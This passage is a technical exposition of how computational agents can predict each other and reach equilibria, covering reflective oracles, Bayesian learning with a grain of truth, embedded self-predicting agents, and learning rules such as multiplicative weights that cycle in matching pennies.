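Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoid the problem with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. It answers questions about programs that can flip coins and query the same oracle, in addition to doing everything an ordinary program can. A query (M, p) consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a fraction p between 0 and 1. It stands for the question "Does M output 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle O answers 1 for yes or 0 for no.

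Let P(M = 1) be the probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with O. The oracle is reflective if two conditions hold for every query:

- If P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

If P(M = 1) is exactly p, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. It uses fresh randomness for every call, even when a program repeats a query. A list of the probabilities of answering 1, one for each query, therefore describes an oracle completely.

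Random answers keep the oracle consistent even when a program does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Let L be a program that makes the query (L, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, L would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty, making x equal to 1. If x were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 with certainty, making x equal to 0. The only consistent value is x = 1/2, so every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin toss. If L makes the query (L, 0.3) instead, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7, so that L outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

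*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains how a program can use the oracle's yes-or-no answers to recover another program's output probability by binary search. For example, the oracle answers the query (L, 1/2) at random. If the answer is 1, the next queries use 3/4, then 5/8, then 9/16. The oracle answers 0 to each of these, so the search closes in on 1/2 from above. If the first answer is 0, it closes in from below. Ten queries are enough to find any program's output probability to within about 0.001.

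The definition also covers programs that may run forever. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and runs forever with probability 0.3, the oracle may treat the probability of 1 as any number from 0.5 to 0.8. In effect, it divides the 0.3 between the two outputs. For a program that never outputs anything, any answer is acceptable.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

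Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle satisfying the definition exists, using a fixed-point argument similar to Nash's. This isn't obvious, because the definition requires infinitely many answers that are all consistent with each other.

An infinite table can list the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query and the probability that each program outputs 1. We can start with any numbers, even inconsistent ones, and apply a rule that corrects them.

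The corrected entry for a query (M, p) is 1 if M's entry is larger than p, 0 if it is smaller, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal. A program's corrected entry depends on its next step. Whatever remains after that step is itself a program with its own entry in the table. If the program stops and outputs 1, its new entry is 1. If it flips a coin, its new entry is the average of the entries for the two programs it could become. If it queries the oracle, its new entry is also an average, weighted according to the table's entry for that query.

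A table that the rule can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle. The rule allows many corrections when there are ties, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply directly. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers rules that send each point to a set of points, and Ky Fan extended it to infinite-dimensional spaces. The theorem requires each table's set of allowed corrections to be convex and nonempty. It also requires that if a sequence of tables and a sequence of allowed corrections to them both converge, the limit of the corrections is an allowed correction of the limit table.

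Both the convexity and the limit condition depend on random answers. As M's probability rises past p, the correct answer jumps from 0 to 1. If only 0 and 1 were allowed at p itself, the set of corrections would have a gap between them, which is where the answer for the program L has to lie. The player that compares two numbers in the proof of PPAD-hardness must also be able to randomize when the numbers are equal.

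### Agents that use the oracle play an equilibrium

With a reflective oracle, Matcher can be a very short program. It queries the oracle on whether Mismatcher shows heads with probability greater than 1/2, then shows heads if the answer is 1 and tails if it is 0. Mismatcher queries the oracle on whether Matcher shows tails with probability greater than 1/2, and shows heads if the answer is 1. Each program makes one query and stops without running the other, so there is no loop.

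Let p be the probability that Matcher shows heads, and q the probability that Mismatcher does. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1 to Matcher, so p would be 1. Matcher would then never show tails, so the oracle would always answer 0 to Mismatcher, and q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, p would be 0 and q would be 1. So q must be 1/2. If p were anything other than 1/2, q would be 0 or 1, so p must be 1/2 as well. These probabilities are the game's only Nash equilibrium. Neither program contains a coin flip, so all the randomness in their play comes from the oracle.

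The same method works for any game in which each player has two actions, 0 and 1, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Each player has an evaluation program E. It runs the other players' programs once to get their actions, then works out the payoff u(1) that the player would get from action 1 and the payoff u(0) from action 0. It outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

Averaged over the other players' randomness, this is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff. The player makes the query (E, 1/2) and plays whatever the oracle answers. In matching pennies, Matcher's E outputs Mismatcher's action, which gives the query above. Players with more than two actions can compare them in pairs and keep the better one each time.

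A player that chooses this way always plays a best response and randomizes only between equally good actions, so if all players do this, they play a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues also prove the converse, that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to play it. To do this, they fix the oracle's answers to the players' queries at the equilibrium probabilities, then use a stronger form of the existence theorem to fill in consistent answers to all other queries.

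Two cars at a crossing can therefore play any of three equilibria, depending on the reflective oracle. With some oracles car A goes and car B stops, with others car B goes and car A stops, and with the rest each car goes with probability 1/6. The cars' programs are the same in all three cases. The theorem explains why agents that predict each other accurately would play an equilibrium, but the choice of oracle determines which one.

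A shared oracle randomizes separately for each call, so the cars' actions are independent once the oracle is fixed. It therefore doesn't coordinate them the way a traffic light does.

Fallenstein and colleagues present their result as a foundation for game theory in which players are an ordinary part of the world. Game theory normally starts from a list of players, but an agent with a reflective oracle needs only a program that describes its surroundings. Other agents can appear anywhere inside that program.

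### Finite sets of queries

A computer can find the oracle's answers if we only need them for a limited group of programs. Fallenstein and colleagues turn any finite set of queries into a game whose equilibria give these answers, provided the set is closed and bounded. A set is closed if its programs query the oracle only about other members of the set, and bounded if no program makes more than some fixed number of oracle calls.

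The set containing only the query (L, 1/2) becomes a game with three players, each with actions 0 and 1. The main player's probability of playing 1 represents x, the probability that the oracle answers 1. A second player, the copy, supplies the answer that L receives when it calls the oracle. A third player, the auxiliary, keeps the copy's probability of playing 1 equal to the main player's.

| Player | Payoff |
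| --- | --- |
| Main | 1/2 for playing 0. For playing 1, the output of L when the copy's action replaces the oracle's answer |
| Copy | 1 if it matches the auxiliary, otherwise 0 |
| Auxiliary | 1 if it matches the main player and the copy doesn't, otherwise 0 |

Let y be the probability that the copy plays 1. The auxiliary expects x(1 − y) from playing 1 and (1 − x)y from playing 0. If x were greater than y, the auxiliary would always play 1, and the copy would always play 1 to match it. Then y would be 1, which contradicts x > y. If x were smaller than y, both would always play 0, so y would be 0, which contradicts x < y. So x = y in every equilibrium. The main player therefore expects 1 − x from playing 1 and 1/2 from playing 0. If x were above 1/2, it would always play 0, so x would be 0. If x were below 1/2, it would always play 1, so x would be 1. Both are contradictions, so x = 1/2,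 the answer we found directly.

The construction needs a separate copy for each possible call because a program may repeat a query. The oracle answers independently each time, but a player in a game acts only once. With n queries and at most B calls, the game has n(2B + 1) players, so ten queries with at most three calls each need 70 players.

Any algorithm that finds equilibria can now find the oracle's answers, at least approximately. Finding the answers is also at least as hard as finding equilibria. The players in the PPAD-hardness proof who choose between stop and go can each be a program that makes a single query. Their evaluation programs form a finite, closed and bounded set, and a consistent set of answers is an equilibrium of their game. A fast method for answering such sets of queries would therefore solve every problem in PPAD quickly.

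An Alignment Forum post, *resource limited reflective oracles*, describes a variant of the oracle that covers only programs with short running times, and reports that this variant is explicitly computable. Deployed agents have deadlines, so they are closer to this case than to the general one.

### Why no program can compute a reflective oracle

Without such limits, the oracle's answers are uncomputable. Suppose there were an ordinary program C that could take any query and calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that some reflective oracle answers 1. We could then write a program D that works as follows:

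1. D obtains its own source code, which Kleene's theorem allows.
2. D runs C on the query (D, 1/2) and gets an estimate e.
3. D outputs 0 if e is greater than 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

D flips no coins and makes no calls to the oracle, so it always gives the same output. If that output is 1, then P(D = 1) is 1, which is above 1/2, so the oracle must answer 1 with certainty. Then e is at least 2/3, and D outputs 0. If the output is 0, the oracle must answer 0 with certainty, so e is at most 1/3, and D outputs 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so C can't exist.

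The same trick fails for the program L because L's behaviour depends on the oracle's random answers. The oracle can set L's output probability to exactly 1/2, a tie at which the oracle's answers may be random. D calculates the oracle's probability instead of sampling an answer, and D's output probability is 0 or 1, so no such tie occurs.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use nearly the same argument to prove that no single program can use every reflective oracle to decide which programs halt. If one could, a contrarian program could use those decisions to calculate a certain oracle's answer about itself to within 1/3, and then do the opposite. They add that a similar argument shows that reflective oracles are uncomputable. D is their contrarian program without the halting decisions, which it doesn't need because C calculates the oracle's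 answer directly.

The argument also applies to programs with deadlines. Suppose every bidding program must decide within one second, and one of them could estimate the oracle's answers about all such programs in slightly less than a second. It could then do the opposite of its estimate about itself, as D does. Computing the answers must therefore take longer than the programs have. An analyst with more time might be able to compute them, but the bidders can't do so for each other while they are bidding. This is Binmore's point applied to programs with a time limit.

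### Guesses that converge without a deadline

Leike and colleagues did find a program whose successive guesses converge to a reflective oracle, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. An oracle that can be approximated in this way is called limit-computable.

The program lists all possible queries in some order. At stage k it has a table of tentative answers to the first k queries, where each answer is a probability in multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It tests the table by running the programs in those queries for k steps each, with the table in place of the oracle. It counts an output only if small errors in the table would not change it. If a queried program already outputs 1 with probability greater than the query's threshold, the table must give 1 for that query, and a similar condition applies to outputs of 0. If the table passes, the program moves to stage k + 1, where it adds one query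 and may adjust each earlier answer by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. If no extension of the table passes, the program goes back a stage and tries a different table.

This search always succeeds in the limit. The fixed-point argument shows that a reflective oracle exists, and rounded versions of that oracle's answers pass the test at every stage. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program can revise its choice there only finitely many times, and eventually it never returns to that stage. The number of tables can still be very large, with 1,025¹⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, at stage 10.

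Suppose the third query in the list has a threshold of 1/2 and concerns a program that counts to a trillion and then outputs 1. Before about stage one trillion, no test runs the program long enough to reach this output, so the table can give the answer 0. Adjustments after stage 3 add up to at most 1/8, too little to turn a 0 into a 1. The search therefore has to return to stage 3, which it does only after trying every later table that builds on the mistake.

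The answer a forecaster sees while watching this search may be wrong even if it hasn't changed for years. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, distinguish limit-computable quantities from "estimable" ones, such as π, which a program can calculate to any precision specified in advance. A reflective oracle isn't estimable, because the program D rules out even a precision of 1/3.

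This also means that no program can compute the missing error bound. Suppose one could calculate, for each query, a stage after which the guess stays within 1/3 of its final value. We could then run the search to that stage, output the guess, and use this procedure as the program C. Leike and colleagues call such a search an anytime algorithm because it has a preliminary answer whenever we stop it. They suggest that the existence of approximations could lead to practical methods, but they describe their results as purely theoretical, and their proof gives no reason to trust the answer at any particular stage.

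In a finite game, by contrast, an exhaustive search over a grid of mixed strategies has a known end, because we can calculate from ε how fine the grid must be. In matching pennies, a grid of whole percentages has 101 × 101 = 10,201 pairs of strategies. The search can be extremely slow in a large game, but anyone can confirm an approximate equilibrium once it is found. A finite test of a partial oracle can refute a table but can never confirm one, because a program that is still running may later contradict it.

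Equilibria of games that never end can be uncomputable. Leike and colleagues extend the equilibrium theorem to agents that interact forever in any environment that a computer could simulate. They show that strategies exist in which each agent responds optimally to all the others, even after events that never happen. These strategies are limit-computable, which means that a computer can produce a series of guesses that converges to them. However, the theorem doesn't give a time by which a guess is good enough to use.

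### Two agents need the same oracle

There are many reflective oracles, and they can disagree. For example, a program T can make the query (T, 1/2) and output the oracle's answer. If the oracle always answers 1, T always outputs 1, and the answer is correct. Always answering 0 is also correct, and so is answering by tossing a fair coin. An agent that knows T's code and has a reflective oracle still can't predict T without knowing which oracle T uses.

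The consequences are worse at the crossing. Suppose car A has an oracle with which A goes and B stops, while car B has one with which B goes and A stops. Each car queries its own oracle, gets the answer 1 and goes, so they crash and lose 5 each. Both oracles are reflective, but A's oracle describes a version of B that consults A's oracle, and the real B consults a different one. This can't happen in matching pennies, because the answer probabilities for the players' queries are the same under every reflective oracle.

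The disagreements can be much larger for programs that never finish, since the definition leaves those answers open. Wyeth and colleagues point out that any probability distribution is computable given some reflective oracle, because the oracle's answers about a program that never outputs anything can encode the distribution. Some reflective oracles therefore aren't even limit-computable.

Two agents could in principle share an oracle by running Leike and colleagues' search with the same list of queries and the same order for trying tables. Their guesses would then converge to the same oracle. But this requires a common convention, which agents from competing companies have no obvious way to acquire. Wyeth and colleagues say that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is critical, but hard to justify in the real world. They think it is more plausible for an agent that predicts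 its own future behaviour, and perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

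## Bayesian agents that learn to predict one another

Competing companies' agents don't know each other's code and have no shared oracle, but they can start with beliefs about each other and revise them as they play. Economists model this as a repeated game between Bayesian players. A strategy is now a rule that gives a mix of actions for every possible record of past play, and a player's prior is a probability distribution over the strategies the others might use. After each round, the player raises the weight of the strategies that made the latest actions likely and lowers the weight of the rest. It always plays a best response to its current beliefs, counting later rounds less than earlier ones.

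Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that Bayesian players approach an equilibrium if their priors contain a grain of truth. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive weight, however small, to the strategies the other players actually use. The players' predictions then become accurate, and since they respond optimally to those predictions, nobody can gain much by deviating. For every ε > 0, their play closely resembles an ε-approximate equilibrium of the repeated game from some time on. The players need to know their own payoffs but not each other's.

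A small weight is enough because a player whose prior includes the opponent's actual strategy can't keep predicting badly. If the prior gives that strategy weight w, it gives every possible record of play at least w times its true probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* restates the result that the total prediction loss is then at most proportional to log(1/w). For example, if w is 1/1,000, the player's forecast for the next round is off by 0.1 or more in at most about 345 rounds on average, however long the game lasts.

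### Grim triggers

Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Each player considers only "grim trigger" strategies, in which a player cooperates until a planned round t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. One of these strategies has no planned round of defection, so the player cooperates for as long as the opponent does.

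Suppose each round counts for 90% as much as the one before. Player A thinks that B will defect next round with probability q, and will otherwise cooperate for as long as A does. If A defects now, it earns 5 and then 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + 9 = 14. If A cooperates until B defects, its expected total is 30 − 18.9q. So A cooperates now if q is below about 0.85, and defects if q is higher.

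Whatever A's prior over these strategies, its best response is to cooperate up to some round and then defect, or never to defect first. That is another grim trigger strategy, so B's prior includes it. Both players therefore have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever. Both outcomes are equilibria of the repeated game, and the priors determine which one occurs.

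Leike and colleagues point out that this fails if the players also consider tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last action. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is about to defect for good and a 20% chance that B is playing tit for tat. A does best to defect first, then cooperate once to see whether B responds by cooperating. This strategy is neither tit for tat nor a grim trigger, so B's prior gives it no weight. Adding it to B's prior could change B's best response, which A's prior would then have to include, and so on.

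### Predicting and optimizing

No prior is broad enough to cope with every strategy an opponent might use. For any method of prediction, there is an opposing strategy that always chooses the action to which the method assigns the lowest probability. In a game with two actions, the method's forecast against that strategy is wrong by at least 1/2 in every round.

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, therefore asked whether players' priors could cover a reasonable set of "conventional" strategies, such as those below some limit of complexity. Each player should learn to predict any conventional opponent and should also have a conventional best response. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would then imply that play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Nachbar proved that these two requirements can't both hold in repeated matching pennies, or in many other games, if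 the conventional sets meet some mild conditions. The main condition is that if a strategy is conventional, so are trivial variants of it, such as the same program with a few extra lines that swap heads and tails.

In matching pennies, for any conventional strategy s for Matcher that doesn't randomize, Mismatcher has a strategy s′ that shows the opposite side in every round. This s′ is also conventional, because it is only a trivial variant of s. Matcher loses every round by playing s against s′. If Matcher could learn to predict s′, it would eventually stop losing, so s would not be its best response. Therefore, if s is the best response to Matcher's beliefs, those beliefs must all but rule out s′. The argument also covers strategies that randomize, because if one of them is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy that it might turn out to follow.

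Suppose the conventional strategies are those that remember only the last two rounds. To learn which of them the opponent is using, a player must track the whole history of play, so its best response needs a longer memory than any conventional strategy has. In Nachbar's (1997) statement of the result, each player chooses a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not play. Nachbar's *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) extends the theorem to a larger class of games.

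Nachbar concludes only that caution doesn't guarantee successful learning. Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players need to be able to predict only optimal strategies, not every conventional one, because their opponents will play optimally. With this weaker requirement, Bayesian players can learn an equilibrium in many of Nachbar's games, including coordination games.

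### Private payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, found an obstacle that doesn't depend on the players' priors. In their example, two people play matching pennies for snacks. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the coins differ, A buys B a Coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows exactly how much the other likes each snack.

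Suppose both players predict well and care only about the current round. As in ordinary matching pennies, they can't both play a fixed action, so at least one must randomize. A rational player randomizes only if both actions have exactly the same expected value. If A values the cone at 1.03 and the milk shake at 0.98, and gets nothing when the coins differ, A is indifferent only if it thinks B will show heads with probability 0.98/2.01, or about 0.4876.

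A's prediction depends on its prior and the record of play, not on B's private tastes. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible records, so A could have made at most that many different predictions. A's tastes could take any value in a continuous range, so the chance that they exactly match one of those predictions is zero.

The full theorem also covers players who plan ahead. This case is much harder to prove because patient players might follow complicated patterns without randomizing. Foster and Young start from a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the actions. They add a small random amount to each payoff once, before play begins, and tell each player only its own payoffs. With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to an equilibrium. This is true for any method of learning from the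 observed actions, and even if "learning to predict" allows occasional large errors.

The result applies to perfectly rational players, who respond to any difference in expected payoff, however small, and it concerns what the players themselves can predict. Foster and Young note that an outside observer may still find regularities, such as average frequencies of heads and tails that approach the equilibrium. An analyst who needs only those averages can be right about a market even while its participants keep misjudging each other.

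### Opponents with no computable best response

Even a player that knows its opponent's program may be unable to compute a best response. Nachbar and William Zame proved in 1996 that in many repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best response.

A simpler game shows how this can happen. Each round, player A chooses 0 or 1, and player B pays A either 1 or 0. B treats A's choice in round n as a guess about the output of the n-th program in a list of all programs. B starts by paying 1 every round. Each round, it also runs all the programs guessed so far for more steps, and if one finishes with an output of 0 or 1 that differs from A's guess, B never pays again. B's strategy is computable, since each round takes a finite amount of work. A's best response is to guess correctly for every program that outputs 0 or 1. No program can do this,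 because for any program P that plays as A, the list includes a program that computes P's guess about it and outputs the opposite.

This rules out an exact best response but not an approximate one. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, everything after round 100 is worth less than 0.003% of the total. A can simulate B's reactions over the first 100 rounds, choose the best sequence of guesses and ignore later rounds. The difficulty matters for the grain of truth because Kalai and Lehrer's players choose exact best responses, and priors that contain only computable strategies may not include them.

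### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues solved the problem in 2016 by letting the players use a reflective oracle. Their class contains every strategy a program can carry out with one fixed oracle, including all the computable ones.

The first step is to list the strategies. An ordinary list of programs includes some that run for ever without choosing an action, and no program can identify all of them. The oracle solves this by dividing any probability a program leaves unassigned among the actions, so every program on the list yields a complete strategy. A prior can then give positive weight to each strategy.

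Next, the best response to such a prior has to be in the class. As in a game played only once, a program can query the oracle for the action with the higher expected value and play that action, so the best response is a program that uses the oracle. Each player's prior already gives this program some weight, so every player has a grain of truth.

Wyeth and colleagues constructed the class of strategies that the 2016 paper lacked and proved its suggestion that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would apply. In any computable repeated game that the players know, Bayesian players with these priors almost surely reach a time after which they play approximately like an ε-approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, if the players care little about the future, each ends up showing heads about half the time. Bayesian players never need to randomize, since some deterministic strategy is always optimal,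 but these deterministic strategies typically aren't in the class. The programs in the class let the oracle break ties.

The same feature explains why Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply. The theorem assumes that whenever the players consider a strategy that randomizes, they also consider a deterministic one whose actions it could happen to produce. The oracle class contains a strategy that violates this assumption. In round t, it queries the oracle for what the t-th program on the list would do and does the opposite, so it differs from every deterministic program on the list in at least one round.

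Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either, because it draws payoffs at random from a continuous range. Programs can compute only countably many numbers, so such a draw gives an uncomputable payoff with probability 1. When payoffs are computable, the oracle has some freedom in how it completes programs that never finish, and this affects the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in expected payoff. A real bidding program's payoffs are computable because it stores them as finite strings of digits, but it has no oracle to produce these ties.

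### When the players don't know the game

Bayesian players can play poorly when they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two who play repeated matching pennies without knowing it. Each sees only its own actions and rewards. Matcher repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while Mismatcher always shows heads, so Matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and Mismatcher one third. Matcher could win every round by always showing heads, and Mismatcher could do much better by showing the opposite of Matcher's pattern.

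Neither player changes, because each assigns a high prior probability to getting 0 for ever if it departs from its current pattern. Both players also assign positive prior probability to the truth, and they correctly predict the results of their current behaviour. But they never take the actions that would show them that departing does not have this result.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, avoids this trap by sometimes acting on unlikely hypotheses. The player draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were certainly true, then updates its beliefs and draws again. In the version for repeated interaction, the player acts on each hypothesis it draws for long enough that discounting makes later payoffs nearly irrelevant, which gives the hypothesis a fair test.

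Suppose Mismatcher gives 95% probability to the disaster and 5% to the truth. A Bayesian player expects 1/3 per round from continuing and at most 0.05 from trying something else, so it continues forever. A Thompson sampler draws the truth about once in 20 times. When it does, it tries showing tails, and its first win that way proves that the disaster isn't real.

If all the players use Thompson sampling over the oracle class, then for every ε > 0, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best response tends to 1. This is true in any computable game, even if the players don't know the rules or that other players exist. The guarantee compares each player only with the best it could do from its current position. If the disaster had been real, the Thompson sampler would eventually have triggered it, and would still count as playing a best response afterwards, since every action would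 then earn 0. The guarantee also doesn't cover situations that never arise, because the players don't learn what would happen in them.

### What the theorems leave out

None of these results gives a time by which the players will be near equilibrium. The bound on prediction errors helps somewhat, but it depends on the prior weight given to the opponent's true strategy. Leike and colleagues suggest a prior that gives a program weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description. If the opponent's strategy takes a million bits to describe, the bound allows about 35 million rounds with errors of 0.1 or more. The bound also covers only forecasts of the next round, whereas a patient player needs to know how its opponent will react many rounds later.

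There is no practical algorithm either, since the strategies are only limit-computable and all the players must use the same oracle.

Finally, the theorems don't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. A repeated game usually has many more equilibria than a single round of it. In the prisoner's dilemma with grim triggers, changing A's initial estimate of q from 0.8 to 0.9 replaces permanent cooperation with permanent defection. A forecaster would need to know each agent's prior, which companies have little reason to publish.

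### Agents that predict themselves

In all the models so far, an agent treats its choice as separate from the world it predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google and several universities released in November 2025, drops this separation. Its agents have beliefs about whole "universes" that include the agents themselves, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent's action can then be evidence about what other agents will do.

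This makes the most difference when agents are similar. Suppose two copies of one program play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. An ordinary player treats the other's action as fixed and defects, because defecting earns more whatever that action is. An embedded agent might believe there is a probability r that its copy will make the same choice. It then expects 3r from cooperating and r + 5(1 − r) from defecting, so it cooperates if r is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory, and they disagree about whether it is rational.

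Mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium of that game, so Meulemans and colleagues define other kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent plays a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are correlated with the others'. In an embedded equilibrium, those beliefs must also reflect how similar the agents are. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria, but reach embedded equilibria only under additional conditions. Subjective embedded equilibria are a weak basis for a forecast, because an agent can correct its beliefs from experience only about the actions it takes. An agent that always cooperates may never find out whether its copy would have defected along with it.

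Meulemans and colleagues supply the grain of truth with the Reflective Universal Inductor, their alternative to the reflective oracle. It predicts universes that may contain agents using the same inductor, and it assigns higher probability to universes with shorter descriptions. Two similar agents take less space to describe together than two unrelated ones, so this weighting leads an agent to expect others to resemble it before seeing them act.

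Meulemans and colleagues see a parallel with agents built on large language models, because these models are also trained to predict sequences that contain both their own actions and what they observe. Many such agents also share a base model, which is one source of similarity in the theory. In Anthropic's Project Deal, for example, every buyer and seller was a version of Claude. But the theorems concern ideal Bayesian agents, and nobody has shown that a trained network has a grain of truth about the agents it meets. Current training also departs from the theory, as Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge. Developers typically start with the predictive model, then adjust it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a high reward in the past. An agent trained this way need not predict how its opponents will change.

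## Learning rules that cycle or turn chaotic

The Bayesian players of the previous section need priors over a set of strategies that no computer can list in full. Programs used in practice follow much simpler rules for adjusting to past payoffs. Theorists have mostly studied the four rules below. In them, u(a, s) is a player's payoff from action a when the others do s, and x(a) is the probability that the player chooses action a.

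| Rule | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Best-response play | next action = the a that maximizes u(a, sₜ) |
| Fictitious play | next action = the a that maximizes u(a, s₁) + … + u(a, sₜ) |
| Multiplicative weights | xₜ₊₁(a) = xₜ(a) e^(η u(a, sₜ)) / Σ_b xₜ(b) e^(η u(b, sₜ)) |
| Replicator dynamics | dx(a)/dt = x(a) × [u(a, s) − Σ_b x(b) u(b, s)] |

A best-response player reacts only to the last round, while a player using fictitious play responds to the opponent's whole record. Multiplicative weights, the no-regret rule from an earlier section, has a step size η that sets how strongly a player reacts to payoffs. As η shrinks to zero, multiplicative weights becomes replicator dynamics, which biologists use to describe competing types in a population.

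### Matching pennies, round by round

Best-response players in matching pennies cycle through the four cells forever. Multiplicative weights adjusts more gradually, but it also cycles. Suppose both players start at 60% heads with η = 1, and each sees the other's probabilities. Heads would earn Matcher 0.6 and tails 0.4, so the rule multiplies 0.6 by e^0.6 and 0.4 by e^0.4, which gives 1.093 and 0.597. After rescaling, Matcher's probability of heads rises to 1.093/1.690, or 0.647. Heads would earn Mismatcher 0.4 and tails 0.6, so its probability of heads falls to 0.551.

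| Rounds played | Matcher's heads, p | Mismatcher's heads, q | p(1 − p)q(1 − q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.0576 |
| 1 | 0.647 | 0.551 | 0.0565 |
| 2 | 0.670 | 0.478 | 0.0552 |
| 3 | 0.660 | 0.395 | 0.0536 |
| 4 | 0.611 | 0.321 | 0.0518 |
| 8 | 0.227 | 0.389 | 0.0418 |
| 12 | 0.382 | 0.858 | 0.0287 |
| 15 | 0.852 | 0.811 | 0.0194 |

After 15 rounds, the players have gone around the equilibrium about once. Both favour heads again, but they now play it with a probability above 80% instead of 60%. The last column measures how near they are to equilibrium. It is 0.0625 when both mix evenly and falls towards zero as either player comes closer to always playing the same action.

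In continuous time that number never changes. Replicator dynamics in this game gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2q − 1) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(1 − 2p).

The logarithm of p(1 − p) therefore changes at the rate (1 − 2p)(2q − 1), and the logarithm of q(1 − q) changes at the rate (1 − 2q)(1 − 2p). These rates sum to zero, so the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant and the players follow a closed orbit. If both players start with a 0.6 probability of heads, Matcher's probability swings between 0.36 and 0.64 forever.

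*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of learning rules that includes replicator dynamics. It proves that in any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, a measure of the players' total divergence from that equilibrium stays constant, and from almost every starting point the players return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. The players may use different rules from the family, and the result extends to networks of players who meet in zero-sum pairs. If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and then cycle among the rest. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) compares the constant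 divergence to the conserved energy of a physical system, such as a frictionless pendulum.

Discrete steps add energy. Each player's strategy can be written as its log-odds, a = ln(p/(1 − p)) and b = ln(q/(1 − q)). Multiplicative weights adds η(2q − 1) to a and subtracts η(2p − 1) from b. In these coordinates, each continuous-time orbit is a closed convex curve, and each discrete step follows the tangent to the current orbit. A line tangent to a convex curve lies outside it, so every step ends on a larger orbit. Near equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²/4), an increase of 11.8% for η = 1 and 0.125% for η = 0.1.

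*Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) credits two earlier papers with the general result that, in zero-sum games, multiplicative weights moves strictly away from any equilibrium that uses every action.

The players' average probabilities of heads still converge to 1/2. Mismatcher's log-odds, b, change by η(1 − 2p) each round, so Matcher's average probability of heads over T rounds differs from 1/2 by exactly the total change in b divided by 2ηT. The log-odds grow only about as fast as √T, so this difference shrinks toward zero. With η = 1, both averages are within about one percentage point of 1/2 after 10,000 rounds. By then, however, each player shows the same side with near certainty for almost 300 rounds before switching. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds similar behaviour in a randomized version of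 the rule, where play concentrates around pairs of fixed actions.

### A game where the averages don't settle either

Fictitious play was a natural candidate for a rule that finds equilibria, since its averages converge in every two-player zero-sum game. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions per player where they don't. *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) gives a simple version:

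| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row: 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row: 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row: 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Two players, Row and Column, each choose 1, 2 or 3. Row wants to match Column's number, while Column wants to choose the number after Row's, with 1 following 3. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability 1/3.

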